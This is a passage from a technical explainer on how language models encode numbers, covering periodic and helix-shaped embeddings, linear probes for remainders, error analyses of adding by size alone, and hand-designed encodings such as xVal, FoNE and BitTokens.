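and picks the highest. Here $v$ is the embedding, and $s_n$ is a fixed list of sines and cosines of different periods, evaluated at $n$. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ compresses the embedding to 100 values, and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the waves into the same 100-dimensional space. If the probe learns how the embedding's directions relate to the waves, it can recognise a number that it did not see in training.

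The tests covered models from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. They used cross-validation, holding out a different twentieth of the numbers each time. The probe's accuracy was zero on random vectors and when the embeddings were shuffled among the numbers. The binary-digit probe had the same structure but was less accurate, so the success depends on the waves and not just on the size of the probe.

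In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted these four embeddings until the probe read them correctly, and left the rest of the model unchanged. On problems involving these numbers, the model's error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication. The experiment is very small, but its result is consistent with later layers relying on the wave pattern.

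Accurate arithmetic does not require regular waves in the embedding. The number embeddings of OLMo 2 32B, the model on which the probe did poorly, show little of this pattern, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. It may build periodic components in later layers, or it may use an encoding that the probe can't detect.

In the later study by Štefánik and colleagues, each value the probe extracts corresponds to a single sine wave, and training sets the wave's frequency, height and starting point. They tested the probe on every layer of six Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, using numbers from about 700,000 passages of recipes, medical codes, legal documents and maths problems. The test numbers did not appear in the training data. Accuracy fell below 80% mostly in a model's first or last layer, where information about a number is spread over many more directions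 than in the middle layers.

In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on arithmetic prompts decoded numbers well from other arithmetic prompts but poorly from ordinary text, while probes trained on ordinary text worked on both. Most studies of number vectors use only arithmetic prompts or bare numbers, so the exact directions they find may not carry over to a recipe or a news report, even if the periods do.

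The depth of the layer mattered much less. A probe trained on one middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B usually worked on the others. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a probe on all layers except one, it was close to 100% accurate on the missing layer, again apart from the first and last layers. No layer overwrites the residual stream, which helps to explain why the probes work across layers.

They also ranked the frequencies in the number embeddings of eight models by strength, and all eight had the same top 63, so they call the representation almost universal. But they lacked the hardware to include models with more than 30 billion parameters, which ruled out OLMo 2 32B, the known exception.

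### Which remainders a linear classifier can read

Identifying a number exactly is enough to work out its remainder modulo anything, but it may take further computation. Fu and colleagues asked which remainders a linear classifier can read directly from the embedding. Their chance-corrected score is Cohen's kappa, which for equally common remainders is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

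For any period $T$, a kappa of 0% is chance, 100% is perfect, and a negative value is worse than chance. The table gives kappa in percent for a transformer with 300 million parameters, trained for the study on 10 billion tokens of web text, and for five larger or better-trained models.

| Model | mod 2 | mod 5 | mod 10 | mod 4 | mod 3 | mod 7 | mod 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300M transformer | 96.1 | 63.5 | 85.4 | 34.9 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
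| GPT-2 (124M) | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 64.5 | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 99.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

Converted back to plain accuracy, the small transformer's scores are 87% for the last digit and only 71% for the remainder modulo 5, even though the last digit determines that remainder. The gap arises because a linear classifier for the remainder 3 has to give a high score both to numbers that end in 3 and to numbers that end in 8, which are on opposite sides of the period-10 circle. The classifier therefore can't use that circle and has to rely on the waves of period 5 and 2.5, which must be weaker or noisier in the small model. In the other five models,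 all three remainders are almost perfectly readable.

The small model's embeddings contain almost no information about remainders modulo 4 beyond whether a number is odd or even. Its kappa for modulo 4 is 34.9, and a classifier given only a number's parity would score 33, because it could narrow the four possible remainders to two and guess correctly half the time. The embeddings of GPT-2 and the larger models clearly contain more information about these remainders.

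This bears on whether models represent numbers as digits or waves, because a linear classifier can't read remainders modulo 4 from separate digits alone. For example, 0 and 12 are divisible by 4, while 2 and 10 leave a remainder of 2. Written with two digits, the pair 00 and 12 has the same tens digits (0 and 1) and the same last digits (0 and 2) as the pair 02 and 10. A classifier that adds one score for the tens digit and another for the last digit must give both pairs the same total, so it can't put them in different classes. To make them separable, an embedding has to contain something that combines the digits, such as a wave of period 4. Digit codes and Fourier codes are equivalent for each digit taken separately, but the larger models also represent combinations of digits.

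Remainders modulo 3, 7 and 9 are harder still because they depend on every digit of a number. Fu and colleagues found that accuracy on these remainders stayed near chance throughout in their own small models. But remainders modulo 3 are almost perfectly readable in Llama 3 8B, and all three are readable in DeepSeek-V3. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Mamba 2.8B scores 99.4 for modulo 3 while the larger Falcon-Mamba 7B scores only 48.5.

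The spectra barely show this, because none of these three periods divides 1,000 and so none gives a clean peak in a transform over the numbers 0 to 999. The usual list of periods, 2, 5 and 10, describes the embeddings in small models well but omits part of what DeepSeek-V3 has learned.

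## How both components share one vector

The vector for 47 has to hold the number's approximate size and several of its remainders in the same few thousand entries. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a formula, the generalised helix, for how these parts fit together. In a blog post, Kantamneni explains why the formula includes a size term. The spectrum of GPT-J's vectors suggested periodic components, which represent remainders, but it was unclear how a model could use those alone to tell which of two numbers is greater.

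### The formula

The helix approximates the vector of a number $a$ as

$$h(a) = C\,B(a)$$

$$B(a) = \left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right)^\top$$

$B(a)$ is a list of nine values: the number $a$ itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. $C$ is a matrix whose nine columns are directions in the model's residual stream, which has 4,096 dimensions in GPT-J. The formula multiplies each column by the corresponding value in $B(a)$ and adds the results.

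For 47, the first value is simply 47. The other eight are the positions of four clock hands:

| Period | Turns completed | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.5 | 180° | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 144° | −0.809 | 0.588 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 252° | −0.309 | −0.951 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 169.2° | −0.982 | 0.187 |

Only eight of the nine values carry information, because the period-2 sine is always zero. The first three hands point the same way for 17 as for 47. The two numbers differ only in the first value and in the period-100 hand, which is at 61.2 degrees for 17.

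With one circle, the formula gives an ordinary helix. As $a$ grows, the point goes around the circle and moves steadily along the line, like a point on the thread of a screw. With four circles, the shape needs more than three dimensions, but all the circles share one line.

Kantamneni and Tegmark took the periods 2, 5 and 10 from spikes in the spectrum. The spectrum also has power at many low frequencies, so their choice of 100 rests partly on an assumption. They picked that period because its magnitude was large and because people write numbers in base ten.

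### Fitting the helix to GPT-J

To find $C$, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran addition prompts with operands from 0 to 99 through GPT-J and recorded the vector at the first operand in every layer. They reduced these vectors to 100 dimensions with PCA and used linear regression to find the 100-by-9 matrix that best reproduces them from $B(a)$. They then reversed the PCA step to turn each column of the matrix back into a full-length direction. The reduction loses no information because each layer has only 100 different vectors, which span at most 99 dimensions after PCA subtracts their average. There are only 100 because the vector at the first operand does not depend on what follows it.

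A regression can find patterns that are not there, so the researchers ran three checks. They fitted the helix on 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, and the helix still did better than PCA. They also shuffled the numbers before fitting, so that 47 might get the vector of 12, and the resulting helix had no causal effect. Finally, they fitted a helix with a single circle, of period 100, to all numbers except those ending in 3, then projected 3, 13 and so on up to 93 into the same space. The held-out numbers landed roughly where they belonged, with 93 between 89 and 95.

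In GPT-J's embeddings, the columns for the circles get longer as the period grows, so the long-period circles account for more of the vector than parity does. Nearly all the columns are close to perpendicular to one another, but so are most pairs of random directions in 4,096 dimensions, which typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016.

The exception is the column for the period-100 sine, which overlaps with the column for the line. Between 0 and 99, that sine is positive for the lower half of the numbers and negative for the upper half, so it has a correlation of −0.78 with the number. The period-100 cosine has almost no correlation with the number, and its column does not overlap with the column for the line in this way.

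A regression has trouble dividing a gradual trend between two inputs this closely related. If GPT-J has a single direction along which numbers advance in slightly uneven steps, the fit would assign part of that trend to the line and part to the sine, and both columns would point partly in the same direction. The overlap may therefore mean that the formula uses two terms to describe a single size component.

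### How much of the vector the helix captures

To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the helix into the model and compared it with four alternatives: the real vector, the first nine principal components, the four circles without the line, and a ninth-degree polynomial in $a$. The table shows how much each one raised the correct answer's score in its best layer.

| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
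|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a \bmod 2$ | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| $x - a = 0$, find $x$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real vector, compared with 74% for the principal components. The principal components preserve at least as much of the variance, so the helix does better because the information it preserves is more useful for adding. The polynomial recovers only 37%. It has degree nine, so it can change direction at most eight times, far too few to follow a component that completes ten cycles between 0 and 99.

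For integer division by 5, however, the polynomial ties with the helix at 4.55, or 83% of the full effect. The answer rises from 0 to 19, staying the same for five numbers at a time. A good estimate of size is enough to find the right answer for most numbers, and the exact remainder matters mainly near the points where the answer changes.

The principal components outperform the helix on this task, on multiplication by 1.5 and on the small equation. The equation is the most surprising case because the model only has to repeat $a$ to solve it, yet the helix recovers just 68% of the effect. GPT-J's vectors must hold something besides the helix that helps the model repeat a number. Kantamneni and Tegmark are confident that the model uses the helix for addition but accept that it may use additional structure for other tasks.

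The row for $a \bmod 2$ shows a weakness of the measure. A polynomial of this degree cannot fit parity across a hundred numbers, but patching one in still produced 0.88 out of 0.98. The measure uses only the correct answer's score, so an approximation that raised the scores of 0 and 1 equally would also look successful.

The line seems to contribute very little. Adding it to the circles raises the effect by 0.38 for addition, 0.53 for subtraction, 0.22 to 0.31 for three of the other tasks and not at all for parity. Size could still matter for addition, because the circles already contain rough size without the line. The numbers from 0 to 99 fit into one turn of the period-100 circle, so each has its own position, which indicates roughly how large it is. A better test of the size component would compare the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 with and without a line.

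The circle also does more than replace the line. In Pythia-6.9B, the best helix with only one circle used period 100, even though its line already tracked size.

### Lines and slow waves are hard to tell apart

The overlap between the line and the slow circle is a mathematical fact about lines, and it affects every spectrum of number vectors. Suppose one entry of the vector is simply $n$, for the numbers from 0 to $N-1$. Its discrete Fourier transform has the amplitude

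$$|F| = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{2\sin(\pi k/N)}$$

at the period $N/k$. With $N = 1000$, the sine in the denominator is 0.00314 at period 1,000 and 0.309 at period 10. The amplitude is therefore about 98 times larger at period 1,000, and the power, which is the square of the amplitude, is nearly 10,000 times larger.

About 61% of the line's power is at the lowest frequency, and 94% is at periods of 100 or more. The waves for the tens and hundreds digits also have much of their power at those periods. The line's amplitude falls smoothly at shorter periods, so it has a little power at period 10 but no spike there.

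Conversely, a collection of slow waves can look like a line. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) developed a theory of embeddings learned from how often words occur together. They assume that the association between two words, such as two months or two years, depends only on the time between them. From this they prove that every principal component of the embeddings is a wave.

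No projection of such a vector is exactly linear in the year, but a linear probe can still approximate the year. The best probe adds up the waves in the proportions of the Fourier series for $f(x) = x$, and its error comes from the missing fast waves. With the ten slowest circles, the error is about 6% of the variance. The theory predicts that the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of waves, and Karkada and colleagues found this pattern for years in embeddings trained on Wikipedia. A successful linear probe for size therefore doesn't show that a model has a separate size direction.

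Years and numbers, unlike months, form sequences with two ends. In the theory, if the association between words fades slowly, the slowest wave for such a sequence completes only about half a cycle over the whole range. Half a cycle of a sine wave, from its lowest point to its highest, has a correlation of 0.993 with a straight line. The first principal component of GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99, which is nearly straight, could therefore be half a cycle of a slow wave. Karkada and colleagues mention number lines as an example of a sequence with two ends, but they tested their theory mainly on dates and places.

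This makes the disagreement between the helix and Goodfire's circles-only description smaller than it first appears. For numbers below 100, the two descriptions differ mainly at the ends of the range. On a period-100 circle, 99 is next to 0, while on a line they are at opposite ends. The circle alone can't explain why the distance between GPT-J's vectors keeps growing with the gap between the numbers, because distances on the circle shrink again once the gap passes 50. GPT-J's vectors must therefore contain something that doesn't wrap around at 100, whether a true line or a slower wave.

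### When one component hides the other

Even short periods can be misleading in a spectrum. When Kantamneni and Tegmark analysed 361 numbers instead of 360, the spike at period 2 disappeared, although the model was the same. Half of 361 is 180.5, so period 2 falls exactly halfway between two of the frequencies that the transform can measure. A component that alternates perfectly between odd and even numbers reaches only 64% of its usual amplitude at the nearest frequency, and the rest spreads over other frequencies. Periods 5 and 10 keep 94% and 98% of their amplitude because 361/5 and 361/10 are close to whole numbers.

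In that case the information was present without a spike. The opposite can happen too, as Fu and colleagues prove in a theorem about when a linear classifier can read remainders. They sort the numbers into $T$ groups by remainder and add up the power at $T$ and its fractions ($T/2$, $T/3$ and so on). Call this total $\Phi_T$. Divided by $N$, it equals the variance between the average vectors of the groups:

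$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert \mu_r - \mu \rVert^2$$

where $\mu_r$ is the average vector of the numbers with remainder $r$ and $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors. If $\Phi_T$ is zero, the group averages coincide and a linear classifier has no difference between them to use. Some power at these periods is therefore necessary. It isn't sufficient, because $\Phi_T$ depends only on the averages and takes no account of how widely the numbers within each group are spread.

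The proof uses embeddings with just one entry. Any number can be written as $n = r + mT$, where $r$ is the remainder and $m$ counts the complete blocks of $T$ before it. For 47 and $T = 10$, $r$ is 7 and $m$ is 4. The embedding is

$$e(n) = A\,r + B\,m$$

The constant $A$ sets the distance between remainder groups, and $B$ sets the distance between blocks, which roughly indicate size. $\Phi_T$ depends only on $A$. Every remainder group contains one number from each block, so the $B$ term shifts all the group averages equally.

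If $B$ is very small, all the numbers ending in 7 sit close together and a linear classifier can separate the ten groups. If $B$ is larger than $(T-1)A$, the blocks no longer overlap, and the last digits run from 0 to 9 again and again along the line. In one dimension, a linear classifier with $T$ classes can only cut the line into at most $T$ intervals and give each a single label. Within an interval, each complete run of digits contains just one number that matches the label. Accuracy can't exceed

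$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{T-1}{N}$$

which for last digits and 1,000 numbers is 10.9%, barely better than guessing.

The plain number line is the special case $A = 1$ and $B = T$, where the formula gives $e(n) = r + mT = n$. A perfectly precise size component therefore determines every remainder, but a linear classifier can read almost none of them from it. The plain line has no spike at period 10, but other values of the constants produce one. In an example from Fu and colleagues with $A = 5$, a linear classifier reads the last digit almost perfectly when $B$ is 0.03, but its accuracy drops to about 11% when $B$ is 31, although the power at period 10 is the same.

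The problem in this example is that both components use the same direction. Suppose the embedding has two entries instead, with $Ar$ in the first and $Bm$ in the second. The power at every frequency above zero is the same as before, because the spectrum sums power over all entries, regardless of direction. But a linear classifier can now use only the first entry, so it identifies every remainder correctly however large $B$ is.

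### A network with spikes but no readable remainders

This kind of interference also happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues compared their 300-million-parameter transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and updates a running state. The two were similar in size and trained on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM's embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's, but linear probes on them stayed near chance for every remainder. Probes on the transformer's embeddings reached a kappa of 85.4% for the last digit.

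To explain the gap, Fu and colleagues looked for the direction in which the remainder groups are most distinct. For each direction $v$, they compared the variance between the groups with the variance inside them:

$$\frac{v^\top S_B\, v}{v^\top S_W\, v}$$

$S_B$ is the covariance matrix of the group averages, and $S_W$ describes the spread of numbers around their own group's average. The highest value of this ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer.

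Within the LSTM's groups, the variance was 8,569 times as large in the widest direction as in the narrowest. Variation among numbers with the same last digit swamps a periodic signal that lies along the wide directions, but a signal of the same power would be easy to read along a narrow one. By Fu and colleagues' bounds, two sets of embeddings that are this uneven and have the same spectrum could differ in their best ratio by a factor of up to about 77,000.

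Fu and colleagues then added residual connections to the LSTM, so that each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. The imbalance fell from 8,569 to 1,048. Kappa rose from chance to 85% for odd and even numbers and to 39% for the last digit, where it was still well below the transformer's. Fu and colleagues don't explain why the change had this effect on the embeddings.

The extra variation in the LSTM may come from something other than size. Fu and colleagues suspect that its number embeddings hold little beyond how often each number occurs, since their spectrum closely resembles the spectrum of those raw frequencies. The theorem applies to any variation among numbers with the same remainder, whether or not it comes from size.

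### Reading one part without the others

A neuron or an attention head reads a vector by multiplying its entries by a set of weights and adding the results. To read the period-10 cosine from a helix, this weighted sum must be 1 for that column of $C$ and 0 for the other columns. Such weights exist whenever the column is not a linear combination of the others, so the columns don't have to be at right angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark computed the weights with the pseudoinverse of $C$, a matrix that undoes the mixing. When they applied it to GPT-J's vectors, they recovered the four circles and the line as separate plots.

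Overlap makes the reading noisier. If two columns have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, reading one without the other means using only the part of it that is perpendicular to the other. This multiplies the noise variance by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, assuming equal noise in every direction. A similarity of 0.1 raises the variance by 1%, but a similarity of 0.8 nearly triples it. In GPT-J, this mainly affects the line and the period-100 sine. A later layer that uses only an approximate size can read a mixture of the two with little loss, because both carry size information for numbers below 100.

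The columns of $C$ are only a small part of the vector. A reader's weights must also avoid directions in which the vector varies for unrelated reasons, and the LSTM's embeddings don't allow this. The best arrangement gives each component its own direction, along which little else varies.

Llama 3.1 8B represents the periodic components in directions that are nearly all at right angles. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on its layer 18 for the sine and cosine of a sum at the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The probe directions were all at right angles to one another, except those for the sine and cosine of period 20, which had a similarity of −0.21. They also found 28 neurons in that layer that form separate groups by period. Each group writes to the circle of its own period, in directions at right angles to those of the other groups. The model can therefore update a sum's remainder modulo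 5 without disturbing its parity.

Feucht and colleagues did not include a straight line among their probes, so their result does not show how well the circles are separated from size. Hu and colleagues measured a nearly right angle between parity and size in Qwen2.5-Math, which suggests that this separation can be good too. Hindupur and colleagues found a single direction for comparing numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, an example of how size can be read without using the rest of the vector.

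Other models may divide the vector less neatly. Juan and colleagues learned a 22-dimensional subspace that controls the answer to arithmetic problems, then kept only the 11 directions that most resembled Fourier waves. Those directions recovered 84% of the full subspace's effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23% in Gemma 4. The Gemma measurement comes from layer 43 of 48, where the vector also has to specify the next digit to print, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a helix fitted to GPT-J may not show where Gemma 4 keeps the numbers it calculates with.

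## Why one component alone is not enough

A rough size narrows a number down to several neighbouring candidates, and a last digit narrows it down to every tenth number. Together they usually leave just one candidate, because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. If the estimate of size is off by less than 5, only one number less than 5 away from it has the right last digit.

In "15 + 93 =", the last digits 5 and 3 add up to 8. Suppose that adding the rough sizes gives 111.3. The nearest numbers ending in 8 are 108, which is 3.3 away, and 118, which is 6.7 away, so the answer must be 108. For an estimate $x$ and an exact remainder $r$ modulo $T$, the rule is

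$$\hat n = r + T \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x - r}{T}\right)$$

The rule gives the right answer whenever the estimate $x$ is off by less than $T/2$. An estimate of 113.6 is off by more than 5, so the rule would give 118.

When GPT-J gets a sum wrong, it is often off by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7% of its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. They checked whether the model was failing to carry, but sums that need a carry were no more common among the answers that were 10 too low. The model's final scores are also high for numbers 10 away from the right answer. Smaller numbers tend to score slightly higher overall, which may be why the low answers are more common.

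### Adding along a line

Kantamneni and Tegmark also ran a preliminary test of how well GPT-J could add using size alone. They took its vectors for the numbers 0 to 99 after the first layer, reduced them to 50 principal components and fitted a line $\ell$ with an $R^2$ of 0.997. To add $a$ and $b$, they added the positions $\ell(a)$ and $\ell(b)$, and counted the result as correct if it was closer to $\ell(a+b)$ than to any other number's position. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

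An $R^2$ of 0.997 sounds precise, but a short calculation shows why it isn't enough. The whole numbers from 0 to 99 have a variance of about 833, and the unexplained 0.3% of that is 2.5. The typical error for one number is the square root of 2.5, or about 1.6, which is already more than the gap between neighbours. Adding two numbers doubles the variance, so the typical error of a sum is $\sigma \approx 2.2$. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the estimate is off by less than $T/2$ with probability

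$$P(T) = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{T}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where erf, the error function, gives the share of a bell curve that lies within a certain distance of its centre. With size alone, the possible answers are 1 apart. A known remainder spreads them out:

| Information about the sum | Gap between candidates | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Size only | 1 | 18% |
| Size and remainder modulo 2 | 2 | 35% |
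| Size and remainder modulo 5 | 5 | 74% |
| Size and remainder modulo 10 | 10 | 97% |

The first row agrees with the measured result. The real test should give a slightly lower result, because the position of the correct answer, $\ell(a+b)$, also has an error. To get 80% of sums right from size alone, the line would need an $R^2$ of about 0.9999. If the last digit is known, 0.991 is enough, which allows about a hundred times as much error variance.

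The calculation is approximate. Each number's error is fixed, so in 15 + 15 the same error counts twice instead of partly cancelling out. The calculation also assumes that the model always gets the remainder right and combines it perfectly with the size. GPT-J's accuracy is well below 97%, so at least one of these assumptions fails.

The choice of 50 components also matters. If $\ell$ is a weighted sum of 50 coordinates fitted to only 100 numbers, even random vectors would give an $R^2$ of about 0.5, so the line would probably be less accurate on vectors it was not fitted to. With 99 components the fit could be perfect, and addition along the line would then never fail. But that line would rely on directions in which the vectors hardly vary, so a little noise would ruin the reading. The test therefore shows that addition fails along a fairly robust line, but it doesn't rule out every linear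 reading.

The last digit also stops being enough as numbers grow, because it can only correct errors smaller than 5. If the error in the size is up to 1%, it can exceed 5 once the number passes 500. The model then also needs the tens digit or a clock hand of period 100. Either one, combined with the last digit, can correct errors smaller than 50.

### Remainders without a size

A model that represented numbers only by their remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 could not distinguish 14 from 24. Those remainders determine only the last digit, so the model would have to guess the tens digit and would correctly identify only a tenth of the numbers from 0 to 99.

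The problem with using remainders alone is the choice of periods. In a residue number system, a list of remainders represents a whole number completely. *Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation* (Kymn, Kleyko and colleagues, 2023) uses the divisors 3, 5 and 7 as an example, so 20 becomes [2, 0, 6]. With the same divisors, 14 is [2, 4, 0] and 24 is [0, 4, 3]. By the Chinese remainder theorem, if no two divisors share a factor above 1, every number from 0 up to one less than their product has its own list. Here the product is 105, so every number from 0 to 104 has its own list, although the three divisors have only 15 possible remainders between them.

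The periods 2, 5 and 10 do not meet the theorem's condition, because 10 shares a factor with each of the others. Together, their remainders repeat every 10 numbers. The remainders modulo 2 and 5 already determine the last digit, so period 10 adds no information.

A network with the right periods could thus do without a size component. Arithmetic would also be simple, because a residue number system needs no carrying. To add 15 and 93 using remainders modulo 3, 5 and 7, the network would add [0, 0, 1] and [0, 3, 2] to get [0, 3, 3]. But 108 is above the limit of 105, so it has the same remainders as 3. Including remainders modulo 2 would raise the limit to 210 and distinguish 108 from 3.

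A size component is still useful because remainders alone don't show whether two numbers are neighbours or which is larger. The lists for 20 and 21, for example, are [2, 0, 6] and [0, 1, 0]. A small mistake in one remainder can also change the number a lot. If the network misreads the remainder of 20 modulo 3 as 0, the list becomes [0, 0, 6], which stands for 90. Even a very rough size would expose this mistake. Kymn and colleagues make their system more robust in another way, by spreading the remainders over vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries. When they added noise to the angles, the range they could decode shrank only gradually.

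They draw a parallel with grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced locations. Because each cell fires at many locations, identifying one of them requires combining cells with different spacings. The precision of this combined signal grows exponentially with the number of cells, compared with linearly when each cell responds to a single place. The parallel supports the mathematical argument for combining periodic signals, but it is not evidence about language models.

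### What redundant periods add

Periods 2 and 5 can still be useful alongside period 10 if the vectors are noisy. On a period-10 circle with a radius of 1, neighbouring digits are only 0.62 apart. A circle of period 5 and a pair of opposite points for period 2, at the same scale, move neighbours much further apart. For digits that differ by $d$, the squared distance is

$$4\sin^2\frac{\pi d}{10} + 4\sin^2\frac{\pi d}{5} + 4\sin^2\frac{\pi d}{2}$$

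The closest pairs are now numbers that differ by 2 or 4, which are 2.24 apart. More than half of this gain comes from the arrangement rather than the added power, since a single period-10 circle with the same total power would separate neighbours by only 1.07.

A number's remainder modulo 100 determines its remainders for the three shorter periods, but a period-100 circle is too imprecise to replace them in practice. Its steps are only 3.6 degrees, so the angle must be read to within 1.8 degrees. If the angle has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, only 28% of readings are close enough. On a period-10 circle the steps are 36 degrees, and the same error leaves more than 99.9% of last digits correct.

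With both circles, a reader would correctly identify more than 99.9% of the numbers from 0 to 99. The slow circle, with a period of 100, serves as the size component here. An error of 5 degrees on it is about 1.4 numbers, which is precise enough to distinguish numbers that share a last digit. Without the fast circle, the slow one would have to be about ten times as large to separate neighbours equally well.

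### A designed encoding with size alone

Researchers have also built number encodings by hand and trained small models to use them. This shows what a network can do when the designer chooses the components of the number vector.

The encoding in *xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023) is the purest example of a size component. It replaces every number in the text with the same special token and multiplies that token's embedding by the number, so all numbers lie along one direction. To output a number, the model predicts a single value on a continuous scale instead of choosing digits.

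This works well when answers only need to be close. Golkar and colleagues trained models with 43.5 million parameters on weather records and compared xVal with four encodings that write numbers as tokens. With the same number of training samples, xVal had the lowest error in predicting the next temperature, and it trained in 9 hours, while the others took at least 19. It also interpolated better on simulated planetary orbits. When a simulation parameter took a value missing from the training data, most of the token-based models predicted values that were in the training data, while xVal's predictions fell between them.

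A model can get a number's approximate size right and still get its digits wrong. In one task, the model had to retrieve a number between −3 and 3 from a dictionary in the prompt. The xVal encoding had the lowest mean squared error, 0.003, but reproduced three significant figures correctly only 6% of the time. An encoding with a separate token for each possible number did so 99.9% of the time, although a few very wrong answers gave it a larger mean squared error.

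The noise calculation explains xVal's score fairly well. A mean squared error of 0.003 corresponds to a typical error of 0.055, while most of these numbers are 0.01 apart when rounded to three significant figures. If the errors were Gaussian and the numbers evenly spread, about 5% of the answers would be correct to three figures.

A high $R^2$ can hide this problem in arithmetic too. On expressions with two to four operands, xVal reached an $R^2$ of at least 0.99994, better than the three token-based encodings in the comparison. But even an $R^2$ of 0.99998 means a typical error of 0.45% of the answers' standard deviation. For sums of two numbers below 1,000 with three decimal places, that would be about 1.8, or 1,800 times the smallest step of 0.001.

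### A designed encoding with circles

*FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite encoding, with circles and no line. It also uses one token per number, but gives each digit position a cosine and a sine whose period is a power of ten (10, 100, 1,000 and so on for whole numbers, and 1 and 0.1 for decimals). For 108, the angles for periods 10, 100 and 1,000 are 288, 28.8 and 38.9 degrees. At the output, the model predicts each digit separately as one of ten positions on a circle.

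FoNE has no linear component, but it still encodes size. Its longest period exceeds any number it has to represent, so the phase at that period never completes a full cycle and gives the number's rough size. Each shorter period then narrows the value down by another factor of ten.

Zhou and colleagues trained models from scratch on arithmetic with this encoding and three alternatives. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

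| Encoding | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100 | 100 | 98.56 |
| One token per digit | 99.85 | 99.71 | 81.21 |
| Llama 3.2 tokens | 97.94 | 91.66 | 8.05 |
| xVal | 0.44 | 3.41 | 0 |

FoNE also needed fewer training examples, reaching 99% accuracy on six-digit decimal addition with 6,400, while the digit and Llama tokens needed 409,600. But FoNE and xVal differ in their outputs as well as their inputs. FoNE chooses among ten digits, while xVal has to predict a value on a continuous scale, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap between them comes from the circles in FoNE's input.

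Changing the period gives cleaner evidence. When Zhou and colleagues represented each digit on a circle with period 5 instead of 10, so that digits such as 2 and 7 fell on the same point, accuracy on integer addition dropped from 100% to 1.55%. That is almost exactly the accuracy expected from guessing between two candidates for each of six digits, which succeeds one time in 64, or 1.56%.

Using periods based on 10 alone gave 100% accuracy on addition, as did using periods based on 2, 5 and 10 together. Zhou and colleagues believe the extra periods make the representations in language models more robust, but their experiment could hardly detect such a benefit because accuracy was already perfect without them.

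Another encoding tested against FoNE gives each digit one coordinate, set to the digit's value. Its best accuracy on decimal addition was 99.3% after 100 passes through the training data, while FoNE did better after six. The model often answered 9 instead of 8. Transformers rescale their vectors between layers, which makes 888888 and 999999 nearly identical in this encoding. FoNE represents digits as angles, which rescaling doesn't change.

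### Bits and mixed encodings

Representing numbers as angles on a circle makes addition easy, because a network only has to add the angles. Multiplication is harder because, to find the angle for 15 × 7, the network has to multiply the angle for 15 by 7, which requires the number 7 itself and not just its angle. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, argue that any correct method must in effect recover the digits, multiply them and convert the result back into angles. Encoding the logarithm of each number would make multiplication easy but addition hard. They tried giving a model both encodings so that it could use either, without success.

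The BitTokens encoding uses the 64 bits with which computers normally store decimal numbers. One bit holds the sign, 11 hold an exponent and 52 hold the digits in binary. For example, 108 is stored as 1.6875 × 2⁶. The exponent gives a coarse logarithmic size by placing the number between 64 and 128, and the 52 digit bits locate it within that range. The encoding also includes the bits of the number's reciprocal, to help with division.

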